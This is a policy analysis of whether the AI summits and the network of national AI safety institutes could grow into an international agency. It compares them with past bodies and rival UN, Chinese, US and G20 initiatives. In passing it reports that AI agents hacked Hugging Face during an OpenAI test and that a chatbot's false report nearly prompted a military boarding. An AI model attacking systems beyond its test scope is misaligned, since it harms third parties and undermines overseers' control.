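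Becoming a formal organisation does not guarantee success. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray studied international economic organisations and found that about 52% were alive, meaning they were working towards their goals. Another 38% were "zombies", which still had some activity, such as meetings, but made no real progress on the task that governments had set them. The remaining 10% were dead, meaning they had effectively stopped operating.

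Gray found that an organisation was more likely to keep functioning if its staff had some freedom to act and it could attract capable people. That supports the case for a good secretariat but weakens the case for creating one for its own sake. If the AI summits gained a charter and an office of five junior officials on short secondments, they could easily end up with better records but little progress towards their goals.

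Gray's percentages do not apply directly to AI. Economic organisations, many of them regional, do different work from a body that tests advanced models, and the summits are not yet formal organisations. But the study shows that a body can keep meeting for years after it has stopped making progress, so a full calendar of summits through 2028 does not show whether the process is healthy or declining.

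### How the AI bodies differ from the precedents

The AI summits are much like the early CSCE. The host supplies the staff, rival powers attend and no treaty governs the meetings. But the CSCE had one founding text, and its follow-up conferences reviewed how governments were carrying it out, so campaigners and governments could return to the same human rights promises year after year. Each AI summit produces a new declaration on whatever subject the host prefers.

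Another difference is that the CSCE gained its offices when the rivalry between its two strongest members was ending. American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss AI, but their governments still compete hard over chips and models. If their relations improved as sharply as US-Soviet relations did around 1990, the CSCE would be a much closer comparison.

The Network has more in common with the Financial Stability Forum. Both are small groups of national specialists with no authority over their members. The United States has had a strong influence on both, and neither included China in its early years. Most of the objections sceptics now raise about the Network would also have applied to the Forum in 2006.

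Three differences make the comparison with the Forum too favourable to the Network. The first is that the BIS gave the Forum an office, staff and a respected chair from the beginning, while the Network relies on Britain as its coordinator and has no outside institution to house it. A government or foundation that wanted to follow this precedent could look for an equivalent of the BIS before writing a charter.

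The Forum's members also had legal powers at home. Central banks and financial regulators can order a bank to hold more capital, so an agreement between them could lead to binding rules. Among the Network's members, only the EU's AI Office has comparable powers over AI developers. The other institutes have no authority to enforce the Network's guidance, and improving the guidance would not change that.

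The last difference is that the Forum had a sponsor. It reported to the G7, and the G20 leaders took it over when they needed a plan. No group of leaders regularly receives the Network's work and asks for more. The summits could have filled this role, but their hosts have mostly had other priorities.

A crisis might not help the Network the way the financial crisis helped the Forum. The regulators whom governments needed in 2007 were already in the Forum, but in an AI emergency the people with the most relevant information might work for a company or the NSA, and neither belongs to the Network. When Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the American government in 2026, the government turned to export controls and its intelligence agencies.

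The OECD could absorb the Network fairly easily. Seven of the Network's ten members are OECD countries, and the European Commission takes part in the OECD's work, which leaves only Kenya and Singapore outside. The OECD's merger with the Global Partnership shows that it can bring in non-members. But the partnership, unlike the Network, had no unreleased models to protect from a larger group of governments.

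The Nuclear Security Summits offer a good model for ending the AI summits, but no agency for advanced AI exists to take over their work. The OECD, the UN and the Network could each take a part, as the five bodies did in 2016, but each would face gaps that the IAEA did not. Governments could still create a contact group now, while the summits continue. If the summits stopped after 2028, its officials would at least know what earlier hosts had promised.

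At present the summits are probably closest to the G20. They move between hosts and rely on temporary staff, and leaders attend partly because they have to commit to little. To stay as useful as the G20 has, the summits would need a steadier group of participants and other institutions to do the work between meetings. The International AI Safety Report already covers some of this work for the science, but nobody follows up on the governments' promises.

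### What five cases can support

Judging by the precedents, if the summits or the Network gain a permanent staff, it will probably be very small at first, perhaps fewer than ten people on loan from governments. A contact group or a merger into an existing organisation could come without a crisis. A larger organisation would probably need heads of government to push for it, which they would probably do only after a shock.

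None of the five loose arrangements became an agency with powers like the IAEA's. The OSCE can observe elections and send missions, and the Financial Stability Board can review its members, but neither can demand entry to a private company's buildings. The IAEA began with a statute that governments negotiated for the purpose. Supporters of gradual growth therefore have good precedents for a secretariat and a standing organisation, but a much weaker precedent for an inspectorate.

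These five cases are weak evidence of how often loose international bodies become organisations or produce inspectorates. Even if the cases were a random sample, the two that became organisations in their own right would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. None produced an inspectorate, which makes a true rate above about 45% unlikely but does not rule out lower ones. The sample is also far from random, because people tend to write about the bodies that changed.

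The cases also differ in too many ways to show which factors turn a network into an organisation. The Financial Stability Forum had a host, a crisis, a sponsor and members with legal powers, and its history doesn't show whether it would have become the Financial Stability Board with only three of these. The crisis may have been essential, or it may only have hastened a change that the growing economies of Brazil, China and India would have forced anyway.

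A better test would start with the informal bodies that existed in, say, 1990, including those most people have forgotten. Researchers could record which had staff, a host and the support of the main powers, and then follow them all for thirty years. They could then measure what share became organisations, and whether those with a host did so more often than the rest. The second result would be more useful to the Network, since its members could look for a host without waiting for a crisis.

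## Whether Washington, Beijing or the United Nations would build an agency here

Heads of government backed the loose bodies that became organisations in the past. By the autumn of 2026, some heads of government were pushing for an AI agency. In September, the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating one, and in November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. But the United States and China are each building their own group, and few of the new plans build on the summits or the Network.

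### An agency grown from the Network would start without China

China has taken part in the summits since Bletchley but has never belonged to the Network. Anyone building an agency on one of them has to choose between a forum that includes China but does no testing and a group of testers that would begin without China.

How much China's absence matters depends on how one measures its share of advanced AI. Measured by computing power, an agency needs the United States far more than it needs China. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. An agency that every country except China joined could in principle cover about 85% of that computing power, while one that every country except the United States joined could cover only about 25%.

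Chinese models look more important when measured by use. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), reports that by September Chinese models were processing about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. An agency that ignored Chinese models would miss much of the AI that people use.

The Network's members can test many Chinese models without China's help because the developers publish the weights. Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3, for example. But by the time testers can download a model, so can everyone else, and it is too late to ask the developer to delay the release. Even this access may shrink. Tanner and colleagues summarised a July discussion among unnamed experts, who saw Chinese developers moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

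An agency grown from the Network would find it harder to impose rules than to run tests. If an agency without China told an American company to hold back a model, the company would object that its Chinese competitors faced no such order, and the American government would probably take its side. So the agency could do useful work for years and then meet this opposition the first time it tried to stop a release.

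China might join later, as it joined the Financial Stability Board ten years after the board's predecessor began. The Network would be harder to join, because it has no public admission procedure and NIST wants its practices to "counter authoritarian influence". Chinese testers are also organising separately. In July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative at a UN conference in Geneva, asking organisations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. If the two groups settle on different methods, they will have the same disagreements as the Network's own institutes had, but they won't be in the habit of comparing code.

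### Four rival starting points

Four other bodies could become the base for an agency, or take the place of one. Tanner and colleagues describe them all.

| Body | Mandate | Members | Who runs it | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Review the evidence on AI each year, for three years | 40 experts from all five UN regions | Co-chairs Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa | None, and it makes no policy recommendations |
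| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring all governments together to discuss AI | All 193 UN member states | Two UN ambassadors, as co-chairs in 2026 | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation on innovation, as Chinese officials describe it | 29 countries signed the founding agreement | Tentative headquarters in Shanghai | No clear commitments, in some experts' view |
| Pax Silica | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths | 24 signatories | US State Department | Non-binding declaration, with some American grants |

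The UN bodies have by far the widest membership. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. But the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue is therefore formally less permanent than the summit series, which has a host for 2028.

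The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN agency answers to governments, so one that grew out of the Dialogue might spend more on training and computers than on inspecting frontier laboratories.

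Bengio links the scientific panel to the summits, because he also leads the International AI Safety Report. The two reports already cover some of the same risks, and the people who write them could work for a future agency. But testing an unreleased model, unlike reviewing research, requires engineers, a lot of computing power and the developer's permission.

China's is the only one of the four with an agreement that creates an organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai a year later. The summits have nothing similar after three years, nor does the Network after two. The experts at the July discussion were still unimpressed, noting that few of the signatories were high-level and that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. Some called the launch more of an exercise in optics. China presented the organisation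 as a way to help other countries build their own AI, in contrast to an exclusive club. That could attract many members, but such an organisation is very different from an inspectorate that could enter Chinese laboratories.

Pax Silica deals with chips, which an inspectorate would care about. The American government launched it in December 2025, and ten more partners joined in June 2026, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. The State Department is offering three grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to certify and track shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with Panama's ports and customs. The system is meant to speed up trade, but Belfield's plan for an AI agency relies on refusing the best chips to countries that break its rules, and a government would need records like these to do that.

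The July experts doubted that Pax Silica had much to offer yet, since it had published no framework or roadmap. They also reported that, after the government's action against Anthropic, many members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. An agency would have to treat its members equally, so a group whose members worry that its leader will cut them off is a poor starting point for one.

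### The direct line between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have also begun to discuss AI with each other outside these bodies. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

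A near-miss may have helped bring about talks between Washington and Beijing. Huxiu, citing CNN, reports that American special forces prepared in the spring to board a Chinese cargo ship because an AI chatbot had produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. A senior analyst spotted the error at the last moment. CNN published the story on 18 September, and two days later American and Chinese negotiators met for eight hours in New York. Neither government has connected the incident to the talks, so the timing is only suggestive.

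In late September the incident channel was still just an idea. China had not said clearly who would answer on its side, and the two governments had not settled who would decide that an incident was a serious threat to national security. The safety institutes could help an official who received a warning through the channel find out quickly whether a model had malfunctioned, been obtained by criminals or done what somebody told it to do.

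But the American side of the talks is led by the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rather than by the centre that tests models. The House bill would also exclude institutes in China from its provision for exchanges with foreign institutes. The Americans may therefore set up the channel without involving the part of their government that knows most about testing.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement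 released after the talks.

A working hotline between the United States and China could make an agency seem less urgent, because the two governments would already have a way to prevent the worst misunderstandings, but it could also make an agency possible. The experts at the July discussion expected little of substance from the UN unless the two countries first cooperated on particular problems, such as how to respond when an open-weight model causes an incident. If they are right, progress between the two governments would help any sponsor of an agency, including one that wanted to use the Network.

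### The September calls for an agency

Much of the demand in September followed an incident that summer in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, during an OpenAI test. On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at that month's General Assembly meetings, compared with three in 2017.

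Some of the calls compared AI regulation to weapons control. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported the first such call a few days before the leaders met. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued that governments had managed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and now had to do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü used to lead the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants. The OPCW may be a better comparison than the IAEA, because AI inspectors would also spend much of their time at private companies.

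The leaders of Finland and Norway made the most specific proposal in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing by qualified evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. It also asks UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Ministers in Seoul had wanted common thresholds in 2024, but later summits did not take them up.

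The call for an agency says that UN members should "build on existing international mechanisms", but it names neither the summits nor the Network. Five of the Network's ten members had signed it at launch: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, Kenya and Singapore. Of the six countries that have hosted an AI summit or are due to host one, only the United Arab Emirates had signed by then.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed by the next day, when the number of signatory countries had risen to 21. Other countries could still sign. But on the same day, according to Aguirre, Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Three days later he agreed to the dialogue with China, which suggests that he objects more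 to international institutions than to talking about the risks.

### Barbados and the one-year deadline

The UN took up the subject again on 23 November, when it held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown with the government of Barbados. The summit was separate from the series that began at Bletchley, though its organisers used the word "safety", which that series had dropped. More than 250 people attended, including representatives of AI safety institutions, according to a Chinese-language report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

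Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported, and he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses.

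States could agree on a framework covering every item in Guterres's list without creating an agency, and leave each government to carry it out. The "independent oversight" could lead to a new body, but it could equally mean a committee that reads national reports. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline.

Several of his aims match the Network's. He wanted a common vocabulary and evaluations that countries could compare, and the Network's members have spent two years working on such evaluations. UN officials could save a lot of time by starting from the Network's guidance. But many UN members had no part in writing it and may not want to adopt the methods of ten governments, however good they are.

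Small states also want things the Network does not provide. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said her government should be able to cut off an AI model in an emergency, and that sellers should have to accept this as a condition of sale. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of AI chips to give every country some basic computing power. The summit's final call included a request for more investment in AI in poorer countries. An agency with a mandate this broad could win the votes of most UN members, but its testers would have to compete with several other departments for money.

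### Where the Network does get a role

The clearest role for the Network appears in the Paris Call, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron of France organised in Paris on 9 November 2026. It is separate from the AI summit he hosted there in February 2025. In the text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They name the Network as one of the bodies that could make test methods and results easier to compare across countries. They also cite the promises that companies made in Seoul as part of the groundwork.

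The signatories went further than the Network has. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their tests in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They promised to work on the risk of loss of control as well as on hacking and weapons. If the Network ran the repository, it would have a continuing task that many governments and companies relied on, and so a good reason to have staff. But the signatories didn't name anyone to run it, and on incident reporting they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help".

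The Dutch list includes nine national leaders and nine companies, and by 23 November Macron counted 18 leaders and 11 figures from the AI industry. Four of the Network's ten members are on the Dutch list: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

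In a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market. If the market were large, this requirement could put pressure on American companies without Washington's consent, and somebody would then have to check that they complied. France could not easily impose such a condition alone, because the EU sets most of the rules for its single market. The EU's AI Office can already fine developers, so it might well do the checking instead of a new international body.

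### Britain's year at the G20

Britain is the most plausible sponsor for an agency built from the existing bodies. It held the first summit, coordinates the Network and provides most of the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. In 2027 it will chair the G20, which includes the United States and China. The G20 turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger organisation in 2009, and it could do the same for the Network.

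The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN in September that he would put AI at the centre of the British presidency. He wants the G20 to agree on common global principles and standards, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He gave more detail on 30 November. Under the proposed "Manchester Compact", countries would support human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The institutes already carry out safety checks, so the compact could give them a lot of work. It will matter whether the compact names the Network, because a government could also meet the principle of independent checks by letting companies hire their own auditors.

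Burnham has to persuade the United States and China, which want different things. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs both countries' support. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. If either country refused, Britain might be left with the "coalition of the willing" mentioned in the Enikos headline.

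Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This lets Burnham adjust British rules to whatever the G20 accepts. But he will be asking other countries to accept safeguards that Britain has not yet required at home. The British institute will also still depend on companies' goodwill for access to their models when the negotiations begin.

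The G20 had a stronger reason to act in 2009, when the financial crisis had damaged banks in its richest member countries and their leaders needed a plan at once. The hacking of Hugging Face alarmed many governments but did most of them no harm. Without a larger shock, the G20 seems more likely to agree on a short statement of principles than to pay for a new institution.

### What the companies want

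Three company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Aguirre, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Network already works mainly on common testing standards, so they were asking for more of the work it already does.

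OpenAI's later proposal is less obviously a job for governments. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the leading laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing one. The Next Web reported that OpenAI wanted to measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered on 4 December to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

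The companies could adopt the agreement among themselves, without a summit, a treaty or an agency, which might make it quicker than anything the UN or the G20 could produce. But each company would gain by reporting a number just under the limit, and its competitors could not check it. If the companies want people to believe in the limits, they will need independent testers. The Network's members are obvious candidates, and they have experience with technical questions like the one Kaplan's objection raises.

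### Whether the rivals will drain the older bodies or hire from them

The AI summits compete with other forums for the limited time of leaders and officials. In 2027 the UN dialogue meets in New York in May, the Geneva AI summit follows in June, Britain chairs the G20 all year, and Guterres's deadline falls in November. A government with strong views on AI safety could take them to any of these forums. In the autumn of 2026 the most ambitious proposals went to the UN, the G20 and Macron's meeting in Paris. That may be partly because no AI summit was due between February 2026 and June 2027, but it still weakens the summits' claim to be the place where leaders deal with advanced AI.

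Funding could also move elsewhere. The largest Pax Silica grant could equal five years of the American testing centre's budget. The State Department did not take that money from the centre, but the comparison gives some idea of the administration's spending priorities.

The newcomers may need the institutes' help to carry out their plans. Nearly every proposal calls for independent tests of advanced models, but none of the four rival bodies has testers with access to unreleased models. Training testers takes time, and companies are unlikely to hand an unreleased model to a new office. An agency with a one-year deadline would have a strong reason to borrow staff from the institutes in London, Singapore and Washington.

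A UN agency could also hire evaluators from outside the safety institutes. Non-profits such as METR, private firms and university groups all test frontier models. The experts at the July discussion generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed beyond the safety institutes. A UN agency might prefer them, because staff from the British or American institute would be bound by their governments' security restrictions. China would surely object if American officials tested Chinese models.

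If a new agency hired fifty of the best testers from the Network's members, it would show how valuable the institutes are but leave some of them unable to do much. Governments could limit the damage by lending staff for a few years and keeping their posts open, as the members of the CSCE did when they opened its first offices.

The summits look easier to replace than the Network. Other meetings can offer leaders a stage and a declaration, and the UN and the G20 also include China. The institutes' working relationships with companies and with each other would take much longer to replace. A rival organisation could bypass the Network itself but would find it hard to manage without the people in it.

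### What would settle the matter

The text that the G20 adopts under the British presidency is the first thing to check. If the United States and China both sign it and it gives the Network a funded task, the Network will have the sponsor it has always lacked. A text containing only principles would change little. If the leaders instead agree to set up a new body, its first job advertisements will show whether it plans to recruit from the institutes.

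UN members can show in New York in May whether they want the Global Dialogue to continue. If they do not extend it, the UN will be in a weak position to host an agency, whatever Guterres's successor says about the deadline. A draft of the risk framework that named a body to carry out tests would be a much stronger sign of support for an agency than another call for discussions.

China's organisation could also do more than sceptics expect. If it published its rules, hired engineers and tested a Chinese model before release, it would do something the Network cannot do in China. A Network member that joined China's organisation could share methods between the two groups.

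The American and Chinese governments could make the quickest progress on China's absence from the Network by running a drill on their incident channel. Technical staff from both countries would try to work out what had gone wrong in an imaginary accident with an open-weight model. If the two teams could agree on what the model had done, an agency with both countries in it would look much more practical. No choice of sponsor would help much if the governments would not let the teams share their findings even on a public model.
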